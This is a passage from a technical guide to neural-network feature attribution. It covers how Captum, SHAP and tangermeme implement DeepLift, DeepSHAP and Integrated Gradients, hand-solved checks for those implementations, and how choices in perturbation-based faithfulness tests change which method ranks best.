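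Averaging over many baselines removes the need for the second assumption at this stage. Chen, Lundberg and Lee remove the need for the first, independence, by targeting *interventional* Shapley values, which fill in the missing features from the baselines regardless of the known ones. This target arguably suits faithfulness better, because under the conditional definition a feature that the model never uses can get a non-zero score if it correlates with one that the model does use. However, interventional values depend on the network's output for unrealistic inputs, such as an old man's age combined with a young woman's blood values. Anyone who wants conditional SHAP values still has to assume independence.

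The remaining assumption is that the units inside the network are linear. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* describes Rescale as finding the exact Shapley value of a nonlinearity's single argument, then sharing it among the inputs as if the whole unit were linear. The result is exact when every component is linear, but otherwise it can be off, as in network $A$. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) therefore classes DeepLift and DeepSHAP as biased estimators. Using more baselines reduces the random error from sampling but does not remove this bias, because each baseline has its own approximation error and these errors need not cancel.

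Less biased methods require more computation. Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation passes probability distributions through the network instead of single values. It comes closer to the exact Shapley values than DeepLift does, but needs many more model evaluations. Refining the rule within each unit takes less computation. Chen, Lundberg and Lee treat Rescale and RevealCancel as the first two in a series of rules that sort a unit's inputs into groups, compute exact Shapley values for the groups and divide each group's value linearly among its members. Rescale uses one group and RevealCancel uses two, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

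RevealCancel's scores also depend on where it divides the contributions into groups. It separates those above 0 from those below. In network $A$ the contributions are 2 and 1, so both fall into the same group and nothing improves. Dividing at their mean, 1.5, would separate them and give the exact values (3/2, 1/2). The 2019 paper tested a variant called RevealCancel-Mean on a single ReLU with four inputs and a bias of 100, using 100 random inputs. It came much closer to the exact Shapley values than Rescale and somewhat closer than the original RevealCancel, with no greater asymptotic complexity. A single unit has no later layers through which errors could build up, so the size of the gain in a deep network is still unknown.

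## Checking the implementation before comparing anything

Two implementations of DeepLift can return different scores for the same network and input. The scores depend on the library, how the programmer wrote the network, and a few settings. A comparison that ignores these factors may measure differences between implementations rather than between methods.

Integrated Gradients is the easiest of the three methods to implement correctly because it needs only ordinary gradients, which every deep-learning framework supplies. DeepLift and DeepSHAP replace the gradient at each nonlinearity, so the software must first find the nonlinearities.

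### How a library replaces gradients

Captum, Meta's open-source attribution library for PyTorch, joins the inputs and baselines into one batch and runs the network on it. At each nonlinear layer it stores the values going in and coming out, then uses them on the backward pass to apply the Rescale rule. Captum does not implement the RevealCancel rule.

Captum does this only for operations on a fixed list. As of June 2026, the listed layers are ReLU, seven other activation functions, max pooling and softmax. But a programmer can apply an activation as a plain function call, which leaves no layer object for Captum to attach to. Newer code intercepts many such calls, including exponentials, squares, the common activations, softmax, products, divisions and matrix multiplications. Captum uses the ordinary gradient for any other operation, without warning, which is correct for linear operations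 but generally wrong for nonlinear ones.

Captum has no rule for several common parts of modern networks, including the SiLU activation and PyTorch's built-in layer normalisation and fused attention function. Layer normalisation is nonlinear because it divides signals by their own standard deviation. Captum has rules for its nonlinear steps only if the programmer writes it out with squares, a reciprocal square root and a product.

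Even a supported function can get different scores depending on how the programmer wrote it. For the minimum function from the previous section, at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), Captum returns (1, 0) if the network builds the function from a ReLU and (1/2, 1/2) if the network calls PyTorch's own minimum function.

Gated networks such as LSTMs need extra care because PyTorch runs each built-in LSTM layer as a single operation, and Captum can't access the activations inside it. Captum's documentation suggests building a custom LSTM from separate operations instead.

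Captum raises an error if a layer object is used twice in one pass, as a single ReLU is in many PyTorch programs, because it stores the layer's values on that object. Giving each use its own layer fixes this. Leaving the network in training mode is a harder mistake to notice. Dropout then switches off different units for the input and the baseline, and batch normalisation mixes their statistics. Evaluation mode prevents both problems.

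### What other libraries do differently

DeepExplainer, the DeepSHAP implementation in the SHAP library, averages over a set of background examples. According to its documentation, it uses Shapley equations for operations such as max, softmax and products, and its PyTorch support is "preliminary". Developers have extended that support one layer at a time. SHAP version 0.48 added the identity layer, which returns its input unchanged, and SHAP (2025) added the layer that flattens an array into a list.

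The rule an implementation uses for max pooling can change the attributions a lot. For the quiz scores of 5, 4 and 0 in the previous section, the Shapley values were \$3, \$2 and \$0. Captum's rule assigns the whole change to the winning position, which gives \$5, \$0 and \$0. Its DeepSHAP class, DeepLiftShap, uses the same rule, so it doesn't reproduce Lundberg and Lee's treatment of max pooling even with the same baseline.

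The original DeepLift code includes RevealCancel but supports fewer architectures. Its FAQ refers users with unsupported networks to DeepExplainer, Captum or DeepExplain, a library from Ancona and colleagues. Other packages implement less of the method under the same name. For example, the "DeepLift" in PyHealth, a library for medical models, applies Rescale to ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, and uses ordinary gradients for operations it doesn't support.

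### A failure without a warning

The most detailed account of a discrepancy comes from tangermeme, a toolkit for models of DNA sequences. Its *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* compares the toolkit's version of DeepSHAP with Captum's. The test network takes a sequence of 2,114 DNA letters and predicts where the protein GATA2 binds. It outputs a total count and a profile of 1,000 values along the sequence.

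For the count, the two libraries gave matching scores, with completeness gaps of about $10^{-7}$. The profile had to be reduced to a single number before it could be explained, so a small wrapper multiplied each logit by its softmax probability and summed the products. Neither library had this custom operation on its list, so both used its ordinary gradient, and the gaps ranged from 0.66 to 1.40. tangermeme issued a warning, but Captum returned the same wrong scores without one.

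Registering the operation as nonlinear brought the gaps back below $10^{-6}$. This takes one argument in tangermeme, but the tutorial reports no way to do it in Captum other than editing a dictionary in the library's source code.

The wrong scores looked convincing. When the sequence contained a strong binding pattern, AGATAAG, both the wrong and the corrected scores highlighted it, although the wrong ones were much too large. When it contained a weaker pattern, GATAA, only the wrong scores highlighted it. The network's predicted profile for that sequence had hardly any peak, so the correction was probably right. A researcher who judged the wrong scores by eye would have reported a binding site that the network barely responded to.

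Newer versions of Captum have a rule for products, so this wrapper may no longer cause the error, but other custom operations still can.

### Settings that change the scores

Correct code also returns different scores under different settings, and the defaults vary between libraries.

A library computes attributions for whatever number the model returns. The classifier in Captum's usage example returns probabilities, but many PyTorch classifiers return logits, so the same line of code can produce attributions for either.

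Captum's DeepLift uses an all-zero baseline if the user supplies none. This is black for raw pixels, but the average colour for images standardised in the usual way. Captum's DeepLiftShap rejects a single baseline, the example in SHAP's documentation draws 100 training examples as baselines, and tangermeme's *deep lift shap* function makes 20 shuffled copies of each sequence. Methods run with their defaults therefore get different baselines. As Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) point out in *Captum*, the user has to choose the baseline carefully. The number of baselines used is also worth checking, because SHAP sometimes takes only a sample of the background data. Its *Release notes* (2026) describe a new log message for when this happens.

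**The integration rule.** Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* gives two ways to approximate the integral in Integrated Gradients. A Riemann sum uses evenly spaced points, while Gauss–Legendre quadrature chooses the points and weights to be exact for polynomials. The default is Gauss–Legendre with 50 points. It converges very quickly for smooth functions but loses much of its advantage when the slope jumps, as in ReLU networks. With three points, it gives an average slope of 13/18 for network $A$ instead of 2/3, so correct code returns about (1.44, 0.72) rather than (4/3, 2/3).

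**Multiplication by the input.** Captum returns multipliers instead of contributions when `multiply_by_inputs` is turned off. Multipliers don't add up to the change in output, and a perturbation test has to treat them differently.

For colour images, most attribution methods return three scores per pixel, one per colour channel. If a pixel's scores are +3, −2 and −1, their sum is 0 and the sum of their absolute values is 6, so the pixel can rank last by one measure and first by the other. The same problem arises in language models, where each word fragment is represented by a vector of several hundred numbers and the user has to combine their scores into one. Adding signed scores preserves completeness, but adding absolute values generally does not. With several baselines, it also matters whether the user averages before or after taking absolute values, because scores of +1 and −1 average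 to 0 but their absolute values average to 1.

### First check: the completeness gap

The completeness gap is the first check because it takes little compute and works on the real model. A gap of 0.01 is negligible if the output changed by 50 but serious if it changed by 0.02, so it helps to report the gap relative to the change.

In Integrated Gradients, the gap comes mainly from error in approximating the integral and should shrink as the number of steps $m$ grows. If it doesn't, something else is probably wrong, such as dropout that is still switched on. DeepLift has no step count, so a gap beyond rounding error means that some operation lacks a suitable rule.

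Rounding errors are easy to recognise because they shrink at higher precision, while a missing rule leaves a gap at any precision. In the count example, tangermeme had gaps of about $10^{-7}$ on a CPU and up to about $10^{-4}$ on a GPU, and switching to 64-bit numbers reduced both to below $10^{-15}$. The tutorial's rule of thumb is that gaps regularly above 0.01 point to an unregistered operation, while rounding usually produces gaps of 0.001 or less. These thresholds come from a single kind of model and will need adjusting for others.

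The software can also compute the gap wrongly. DNA models often need a correction to the multipliers, because one letter at a position rules out the other three. Captum applied this correction before computing the gap, so it reported gaps between −2.3 and −3.8 for scores whose true gap was about $10^{-7}$. With several baselines, computing a gap for each pair of input and baseline is better than averaging, because positive and negative gaps can cancel in an average.

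SHAP runs a similar check by default and stops with an error if the check fails. This is sometimes a false alarm, and Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of shap* lists a fix for tolerances that were too tight. But an issue report on GitHub warns that switching the check off may leave inaccurate values, so it is better to find out which operation caused the error.

A zero gap does not show that the scores are faithful, because it constrains only their sum. Captum's softmax rule provides an example. Take a classifier with two classes and two features, $a$ and $b$, and the logits

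$$z_1 = a + b, \qquad z_2 = b$$

Feature $b$ raises both logits equally, so it has no effect on the probabilities. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the probability of the first class rises from 0.5 to 0.731, entirely because of $a$. Integrated Gradients correctly returns (0.231, 0).

Captum's rule for softmax layers treats each probability as if it depended only on its own logit. The logit $z_1$ rises by 2, so the multiplier is 0.231/2 and each feature gets about 0.116. The result is worse if the network calls softmax as a function. To avoid numerical overflow, the code first subtracts the larger logit from both, which turns (2, 1) into (0, −1). Only the second logit then seems to have changed, and only $b$ feeds into it, so the scores are (0, 0.231). The completeness gap is zero in both cases.

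The repair in the genomics example has a similar weakness. Registering the wrapper's operation assigns each output's change to the logit at the same position, although the softmax makes every output depend on all 1,000 logits. This closes the gap whether or not the change is assigned to the right logits. The match between the corrected scores and the predicted profile is stronger evidence for the repair.

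### Second check: a linear model

In a linear model, all three methods should return $w_i(x_i - x_i')$. For

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 5$$

with an input of (4, 1) and a baseline of (1, 0), the scores should be (6, −3). A program that multiplies by the input instead of its difference from the baseline returns (8, −3), and one that takes absolute values returns (6, 3). A baseline other than zero is essential here, because with a zero baseline the first of these errors disappears. It also helps to give every feature a different weight, so that swapped features or a wrong class index show up.

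This check tests whether the code around the method handles the target, baseline, signs and feature order correctly. It can't test the rules for nonlinearities, so a library without them would pass.

### Third check: a small network solved by hand

The small functions from the previous section fill this gap. Each one separates two calculations that are easy to confuse:

| Function, baseline 0 | Scores | What they indicate |
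|---|---|---|
| Network $B$ at (1, 2) | (1/3, 2/3) | Integrated Gradients |
| | (1/2, 1/2) | DeepLift |
| $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at (1, 3) | (1, 0) | Rescale |
| | (1/2, 1/2) | RevealCancel |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ at (2, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | DeepLift with a rule for products |
| | (1, 1) | DeepLift with the ordinary gradient for products |
| Maximum of (5, 4, 0) | (5, 0, 0) | All credit to the winner |
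| | (3, 2, 0) | Shapley values |

Network $A$ is less useful here because Integrated Gradients and DeepLift give the same scores on it. The two-class softmax example is a good addition for anyone who plans to explain probabilities.

The test network should contain the same kinds of layer as the real one, written in the same way. A library that handles a ReLU layer correctly may still miss a SiLU or a fused attention call, and a hand-solved network without those operations can't reveal the error. Passing this check shows that the program follows a particular rule, but not that the rule gives faithful scores.

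### Fourth check: a second library

The last check is to run another library on the real model with the same weights, input, baselines and output. Two implementations of Rescale should agree within rounding error, and two implementations of Integrated Gradients within their integration errors. If they don't, testing both libraries on the small networks usually shows which one is responsible.

Agreement between libraries is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems, because they borrow from one another. tangermeme's *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP* describes its code as based on Captum's, and according to comments in Captum's source, its rule for products follows SHAP's. In the genomics example, the two libraries gave the same wrong scores until the user registered the missing operation. For Integrated Gradients, one can write a more independent reference implementation in a few lines of code.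 For DeepSHAP, one can compute exact Shapley values on a network with few features, although a correct DeepSHAP implementation will often differ from them.

### XAI-Units: a set of networks with known answers

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) turned tests of this kind into a benchmark, *XAI-Units*. They wrote small networks by hand, each with one known behaviour, and paired each network with synthetic data. In one network, two features interact; in another, one feature cancels a second; in a third, some features have no effect on the predicted class. They ran Captum's versions of DeepLift, Integrated Gradients and several other methods, but not DeepSHAP, on 1,000 inputs per test and repeated the experiment five times.

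| Hand-built network | DeepLift error | Integrated Gradients error | Sampled Shapley values error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Interacting features | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 |
| Cancelling features | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 |
| Features irrelevant to the class | 62.9 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

DeepLift and Integrated Gradients had the same average error on every hand-built network except the last one in the table. That network ends in a softmax, and its irrelevant features raise all the logits equally, like $b$ in the two-class example. Lee and colleagues traced DeepLift's error to Captum. Shrikumar and colleagues subtract the mean over all classes when explaining logits, but Captum did this only when explaining probabilities. Explaining the logits instead reduced the error to 0.991, and adding the missing subtraction reduced it to 0.000.

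Captum's current code no longer contains the misplaced step, but the two-class example shows that its softmax rules can still give credit to irrelevant features. The advice to explain logits and subtract the mean therefore still applies.

Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data. In these networks, DeepLift's error on the irrelevant features was only 0.002, so testing only trained networks would not have exposed the bug. Trained networks are also harder to interpret because they only approximate the intended function, so a method may score poorly for correctly describing a network's mistakes.

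The "known answers" also depend on a choice. Lee and colleagues computed them by resetting features to the baseline in a fixed order. For interacting features, their order gives all the credit for the interaction to one feature, whereas the Shapley value splits it equally, so the Shapley error of 0.073 at least partly reflects a different convention. For cancelling features, the known answers are large, opposite scores for the two features. The Shapley value does better on this test because it gives half those scores, while DeepLift and Integrated Gradients give both features 0. The benchmark is most convincing where the answer doesn't depend on the order, as with the weighted sum and the irrelevant features.

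In the image tests, Lee and colleagues measured how much of the attribution fell on the shape that the network had to classify. For a convolutional network, the share was 94% for DeepLift and 95% for Integrated Gradients. The shares fell to 52% and 53% when certain shapes appeared more often with certain backgrounds in the data. Lee and colleagues explained the drop by the network's reliance on the background. An attribution with a low share on the shape could therefore still be faithful to the network.

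### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies, and several items cover the choices in this section. Researchers should state which output they explained, what counts as a feature, and whether they took absolute values, normalised or aggregated the scores. They should also report the baselines, how they represented missing features, the path and number of integration steps, the approximation error, and any random seeds used for sampling. The other items cover the axioms the method satisfies, a check that the scores change when the network's weights are randomised, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the method's known weaknesses in that setting.

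Their worked example for Integrated Gradients shows how short such a report can be. It attributes the logit of an image classifier's predicted class to individual pixels, with a heavily blurred copy of the image as the baseline. It uses 200 steps, and the integration error is below 1% compared with a run of 2,000 steps.

The checklist doesn't explicitly include the library and its version, the DeepLift rule, or the operations that received ordinary gradients. For DeepLift and DeepSHAP, these belong in the report too, because changing the library version can alter the scores even when everything on the checklist stays the same.

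To investigate a disagreement between two methods, Sarpong and Commey also suggest first confirming that both explain the same output at the same level of detail, then comparing their baselines and their treatment of missing features, and then measuring each method's approximation error against a run that uses more compute. One should report that the methods themselves disagree only if all of these match.

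## Designing a perturbation test

Even when the code is correct, there is no standard test for deciding which method's scores describe the network best. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanation quality. They sorted the measures into 41 groups and reported no consensus on which to use. Most perturbation tests for feature attributions follow one of five designs: ranked removal, insertion, sensitivity-n, infidelity, and removal with retraining. Each design involves several smaller choices, some of which can determine which method ranks first.

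### Removing features in ranked order

In ranked removal, the tester sorts an input's features by attribution score, then replaces them one at a time with a neutral value such as zero. Earlier replacements stay in place, and the tester records the model's output after each one until every feature has been replaced. The order can be most-relevant-first, starting with the highest-scoring feature, or least-relevant-first, starting with the lowest.

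If a linear model's output of 10 is the sum of feature contributions of 4, 3, 2 and 1, removing the most relevant features first gives outputs of 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0. Removing the least relevant first gives 10, 9, 7, 4 and 0.

To turn a curve into one number, rescale the outputs to run from 1 to 0 and take the area underneath. If $y_t$ is the rescaled output after $t$ of $T$ steps, the area is

$$A = \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{y_0}{2} + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} y_t + \frac{y_T}{2}\right)$$

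The area is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1)/4 = 0.375 for the most-relevant-first order and 0.625 for the least-relevant-first order. A random order averages 0.5. A good attribution method gives a low area in the first order and a high area in the second. The difference between the two areas here, 0.25, is the largest that any ranking can achieve on this model.

A steep fall in the output under the first order shows that the top features were necessary for it, and a slow fall under the second order shows that they were enough to sustain it. The online metrics catalogue of DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists ways to summarise the curves, including the area under one curve, the area over it, and the area between the two orders, sometimes with extra weight on the early steps.

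Random removal averages 0.5 here only because the model is linear. The saturated network from the first section, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ at (1, 1), outputs 1, 1, 0 as the features are removed, in either order, so every attribution method gets an area of 0.75, which would be very poor on the linear model. Areas from different models therefore can't be compared by themselves, so every test needs a random removal order on the same model as a control. For images, an edge detector is a useful second control because it produces plausible outlines without using the model. A method that can't beat it has given little evidence that its attributions reflect the model.

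**Insertion** starts from the fully replaced input and restores features, highest score first. In the linear example the outputs are 0, 4, 7, 9 and 10, with an area of 0.625, and a high area is good here. Least-relevant-first removal passes through the same altered inputs in reverse, so it gives the same outputs in reverse order. Insertion therefore adds no information if removal has already been run in both orders, unless it starts from a different fully replaced input, such as a blurred photograph instead of a black one.

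### Testing the size of the scores

Ranked removal uses only the order of the scores, so scores of (4, 3, 2, 1) and (400, 3, 2, 1) give the same result. Sensitivity-n and infidelity also use their magnitudes. DFKI's catalogue groups these two metrics together because both compare the model's response with the change predicted from the attributions.

An attribution satisfies **sensitivity-n** if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features,

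$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})$$

where $x_{\setminus S}$ is the input with the features in $S$ replaced by their baseline values. When $n = d$, this is completeness. Ancona and colleagues, who introduced the property, proved that the methods they studied satisfy it for all $n$ only if the model behaves linearly. The saturated network shows why. Removing either feature alone changes nothing, so sensitivity-1 requires scores of 0 and 0, but removing both changes the output by 1, so sensitivity-2 requires the scores to sum to 1.

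Testers therefore measure how closely a method's scores match the actual changes in output. Ancona and colleagues drew 100 random sets of features of each size $n$, from one feature up to about 80% of them, and computed the correlation between the summed scores and the changes in output. They averaged this over about a thousand inputs per dataset. A correlation close to 1 is good. Plotting it against $n$ is useful because methods can do well at different sizes. Occlusion, which scores each feature by removing it alone, is perfect at $n = 1$ by construction and got worse as $n$ grew in all their experiments.

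**Infidelity** comes from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). It is the expected squared error of the predicted change:

$$\mathrm{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\left[\left(\sum_i (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)\, a_i - \left(f(x) - f(\tilde{x})\right)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is a randomly altered copy of the input, and a good score is close to 0. The $a_i$ have to be slopes or multipliers, because the formula multiplies them by the change in each feature. Suppose a feature has the value 2, a baseline of 0 and a contribution of 4, so its multiplier is 2. Lowering the feature from 2 to 1 lowers the output by 2, which equals the multiplier times the change. Using the contribution instead would give a fall of 4. The tester must therefore either divide contributions from Integrated Gradients, DeepLift or DeepSHAP by $x_i - x_i'$ or get the multipliers directly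 from the library.

The distribution of $\tilde{x}$ matters most in this test. The 2019 paper shows that many existing explanation methods minimise infidelity, each for a different kind of perturbation. The plain gradient minimises it for very small random noise, and occlusion does so when the perturbation resets one random feature. If the perturbation always resets the whole input to the baseline, infidelity is the squared completeness gap, and every complete method scores 0. Lundberg and Lee showed that the Shapley value is optimal for a particular weighting of random feature sets, which should help DeepSHAP to the extent that it approximates Shapley values. A claim of lowest infidelity therefore means little without a description of the perturbation.

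In the linear example, how much the same mistake affects the test result depends on the design. The table gives results for five sets of scores on the model with contributions 4, 3, 2 and 1. The infidelity test resets one random feature.

| Scores | Most-relevant-first area (low is good) | Sensitivity-1 correlation (high is good) | Infidelity (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 2, 1), correct | 0.375 | 1 | 0 |
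| (3, 4, 2, 1), top two swapped | 0.400 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| (8, 6, 4, 2), doubled | 0.375 | 1 | 7.5 |
| (14, 13, 12, 11), 10 added to each | 0.375 | 1 | 100 |
| (1, 2, 3, 4), reversed | 0.625 | −1 | 5 |

The doubled scores rank the features perfectly but have worse infidelity than the reversed scores. Neither the doubling nor the added 10 changes the correlation, because for sets of a fixed size they only scale or shift the predicted changes. Ranked removal is the better test for a user who needs to know which features matter most, while a user who will read a score as "this feature added 8 to the output" needs infidelity or a completeness check.

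### The replacement value

A network usually can't run with a feature missing, so the tester has to replace the feature's value with another one. The attribution methods similarly use a baseline to represent missing features. If the test uses the same replacement values as a method's baseline, that method has an advantage.

All three methods give the same scores on a linear model such as $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2$ if they use the same baseline. At the input (5, 3), a baseline of (0, 0) gives scores of (5, 3) and ranks $x_1$ first. A baseline of (4, 0), which might be the data mean, gives (1, 3) and ranks $x_2$ first. The table shows the most-relevant-first areas for two replacement values.

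| Baseline of the attribution | Replace with (0, 0) | Replace with (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.438 | 0.625 |
| (4, 0) | 0.563 | 0.375 |

Each attribution scores better when the replacement values match its baseline, although both are exactly right about the change they describe. A comparison is therefore biased against DeepSHAP if it runs Integrated Gradients and DeepLift with a baseline of zeros, runs DeepSHAP with 100 training examples, and then removes features by setting them to zero. Replacing features with draws from those training examples would bias the comparison in DeepSHAP's favor.

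Matching the test's replacement value to the attribution baseline also hides a flaw in black baselines, which always give black pixels a score of 0, even when those pixels matter to the prediction. Replacing them with black changes nothing, so the test can't reveal the error.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, gives a reasonable argument for matching the replacement to the baseline anyway. An attribution's meaning depends on its baseline, so a test with a different replacement measures something the attribution doesn't describe. This is right for a single method, but a comparison is fairer if every method uses the same baselines and the test is run once with matching replacements and again with at least one other replacement. The ranking of methods is much more convincing if it stays the same across these runs.

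Rankings of attribution methods often change with the replacement strategy. In *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (2023), Schlegel and Keim tried 16 replacement strategies on seven attribution methods, including all three compared here, and counted how many predictions flipped. On FordA, a set of sensor recordings, the plain gradient did best when they replaced stretches of the signal with values below the normal range, flipping 2,088 of 3,601 predictions. When they used zeros, occlusion did best. On another dataset, replacing values with the overall maximum flipped 8,906 of 8,926 predictions for the best method. However, their procedure could replace up to three-quarters of a recording, which might flip most predictions regardless of the order in which values are replaced. The number of flips therefore needs to be compared with the number from a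 random or reversed order.

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, did compare the two orders. Their degradation score is the average height of the least-relevant-first curve above the most-relevant-first curve:

$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(y_t^{\text{least}} - y_t^{\text{most}}\right)$$

The score is 0.25 in the linear example and averages about 0 for a random ranking. For Integrated Gradients on one network and one dataset, Wafer, replacing each value with a local average gave a score of 0.198, while replacing it with random noise gave −0.105. The attributions were the same in both cases, but the second score would suggest that they were worse than random.

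### Replacement values that resemble a class

Baer and colleagues also found that a classifier may associate the replacement value itself with one of its classes. If the classifier associates a flat line at zero with class 0, zeroing parts of a class 1 recording pushes the prediction towards class 0, as intended. But zeroing parts of a class 0 recording only reinforces the prediction, so it seems to have no effect even when the attributions are perfect.

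They tested this on four time-series datasets with two networks and five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients but not DeepLift or DeepSHAP. To expose the effect, they subtracted a penalty for uneven performance across classes. With two classes and their default weight, the adjusted score is

$$\mathrm{DS}_c = \overline{\mathrm{DS}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left|\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_1 - \overline{\mathrm{DS}}_0\right|$$

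Integrated Gradients, tested on FordA with the InceptionTime network and zeros as the replacement, had an average score of 0.173 and an adjusted score of 0.000. The sample had equal numbers from both classes, so one class must have scored about 0.35 and the other about 0. The replacement strategies with the best averages often had the largest differences between classes.

When the classes are equally common in the sample, this formula gives the lower of the two class scores. A method can therefore score low because of how the model works. For example, a fault detector might report "normal" unless it finds a particular pattern. Removing parts of a normal recording then has no effect, whatever the attributions are. A method that does very well on the faulty recordings gets the same adjusted score, 0, as one that does badly on both classes, so the two class scores are more informative than the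 adjusted score. If perturbation never changes the predictions for one class, a replacement value that pushes predictions towards the other class may make it testable. In the experiments with constant values, 0.5 often worked better than 0 on the two Ford datasets, but the best constant varied with the dataset and the network.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike the images the network was trained on. When the output falls, the cause may be the lost information or the unfamiliar image, and the test can't distinguish between them. This objection applies to every design so far. Cai and colleagues note that earlier work also showed that one can search directly for a removal order that changes the output as much as possible. Such an order would score best on the test, but it may reflect how the network responds to damaged images more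 than how it processed the original.

Perturbation tests use strange inputs, but the network's response to a strange input is still a fact about $f$. The attribution methods also rely on such inputs, including darkened photographs and hybrids of input and baseline. A user who wants to know how $f$ behaves between the input and the baseline can accept them, but they are a more serious problem for someone who wants to know how the network handles real photographs.

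The tester can reduce the problem by filling the gap with something more natural, such as a blur, neighbouring values or the output of a generative model. However, a good generative model may restore the information that the test removed, for example by redrawing a dog's missing ear from the rest of the dog. Cai and colleagues also object that using a generative model takes away precise control over what changes. Ancona and colleagues judged averaging over plausible image patches to be extremely slow and only slightly better than using a fixed value.

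Comparing the two removal orders cancels part of the distortion, because both damage the input. Some distortion remains because one ranking may remove a solid block of pixels and another may remove scattered pixels, which damages the input differently. Giving more weight to the early steps, when the input is still mostly intact, reduces the problem further but ignores the lower part of the ranking. Training the network on partly masked inputs makes the test inputs resemble its training data, but the test then evaluates a different network from the one the user wanted to explain.

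### Removing features and retraining

The most thorough remedy is ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019. The tester computes attributions for the whole dataset, including the training images, removes the top-scoring fraction of features from every input, trains a new network on the altered data and measures its accuracy. The score is the loss in accuracy:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{original network}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{network retrained after removal})$$

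Removing the features that a good attribution method ranks highest should cause a larger loss than removing features at random. The new network was trained on altered inputs, so they are no longer outside its training distribution.

Surprisingly, many popular methods did no better than random in ROAR. Cai and colleagues reproduced this result for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and Integrated Gradients with 90% of the features removed. They argue persuasively that the fault lies mainly in the test.

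Redundant features are part of the problem. Suppose a hospital records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the network uses only the Celsius column. A faithful attribution gives the Fahrenheit column a score of 0. When the tester removes the Celsius column and retrains the network, it learns to use Fahrenheit instead, and accuracy barely falls. The attribution was right about the old network, but ROAR measured what a new network could learn from the remaining data.

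The signs of the scores cause a second problem, because removing the highest scores first leaves strongly negative features in place. These features counted against the predicted class, often because they supported a similar class more strongly, and a retrained network can learn a lot from them. In one image of a kite, the remaining negative pixels were on the kite. Ranking by absolute value removes these pixels too, and on that dataset it lowered the retrained accuracy to 6% below the result of random removal, as expected from a working method.

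Cai and colleagues mainly propose keeping the top-scoring features, removing the rest, and looking for high accuracy after retraining. They retrain only the last layer of the network being explained, which saves time and leaves most of that network intact. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

Integrated Gradients came first in this test on all three small image datasets, and the researchers treat the agreement with theory as evidence that the test works. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because they expected Integrated Gradients to win due to its explicit baseline, and the test removes features by setting them to that same baseline. The shared baseline doesn't guarantee a win, however, since Integrated Gradients was nearly indistinguishable from random on a transformer trained on a much larger image collection.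 The researchers didn't test DeepLift or DeepSHAP.

Retraining also can't remove every clue. If the removed pixels trace an object's outline, a new network can learn to recognise it.

### Positive and negative scores

All three methods give signed scores, so the tester must decide whether to rank features by absolute value or by signed value. A feature that scores −5 has a large effect but counts against the predicted class, so it ranks near the top by absolute value and near the bottom by signed value. If the test measures how far the output for the predicted class falls, a ranking by absolute value will do poorly, because removing the −5 feature raises the output.

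Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, describe how cancellation between positive and negative contributions distorts tests that remove many features at once. Suppose a linear model has contributions of +5, −5, +1 and +1. A correct ranking by size puts the +5 and −5 features first, and removing them together doesn't change the output. If a poor method ranks the two small features first, removing them changes the output by 2, so the poor method scores higher. These tests favour methods whose top features all push the output in the same direction.

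Their remedy, the cumulative prediction difference, removes features one at a time in order of absolute score and adds up the size of every change:

$$\mathrm{CPD} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left\lVert F(x_t) - F(x_{t+1}) \right\rVert_1$$

Here $F$ is the list of class probabilities, $x_t$ is the input after $t$ removals, and the bars mean the sum of absolute differences over the classes. A higher total is better. If we apply the same idea to the linear output, the correct ranking now scores 5 + 5 = 10 and the poor one 1 + 1 = 2. A companion measure removes the features with the lowest absolute scores first, and for that measure a lower total is better.

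Ranking scores by absolute value or with their signs makes a large difference on real data. Jang and colleagues explained a network that predicts deaths in intensive care. When they ranked the Integrated Gradients scores by absolute value and masked the top 10% of points, 97.4% of predictions stayed the same. When they ranked the same scores with their signs, only 85.5% did, so the signed ranking looked much better. On the cumulative measure, the absolute ranking looked better, with 0.342 against 0.248 for the signed one.

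The comparison between methods changed too. After 20% masking, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift both left 97.4% of predictions unchanged. DeepLift did better on cross-entropy (0.374 against 0.132), which measures how far the predicted probabilities moved from the original prediction. Integrated Gradients did far better on the cumulative measure (0.342 against 0.142). The network was a GRU, which multiplies signals through gates as an LSTM does, so part of DeepLift's low cumulative score may come from how the software handled the gates.

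The cumulative measure ranks features by absolute value, so a method that gets every sign wrong scores as well as one that gets them all right. It also gives a high score to any ranking that makes the output jump up and down, and Jang and colleagues warn against alternating positive and negative features to inflate the score. The measure works best alongside a signed test.

### Step size, output and normalisation

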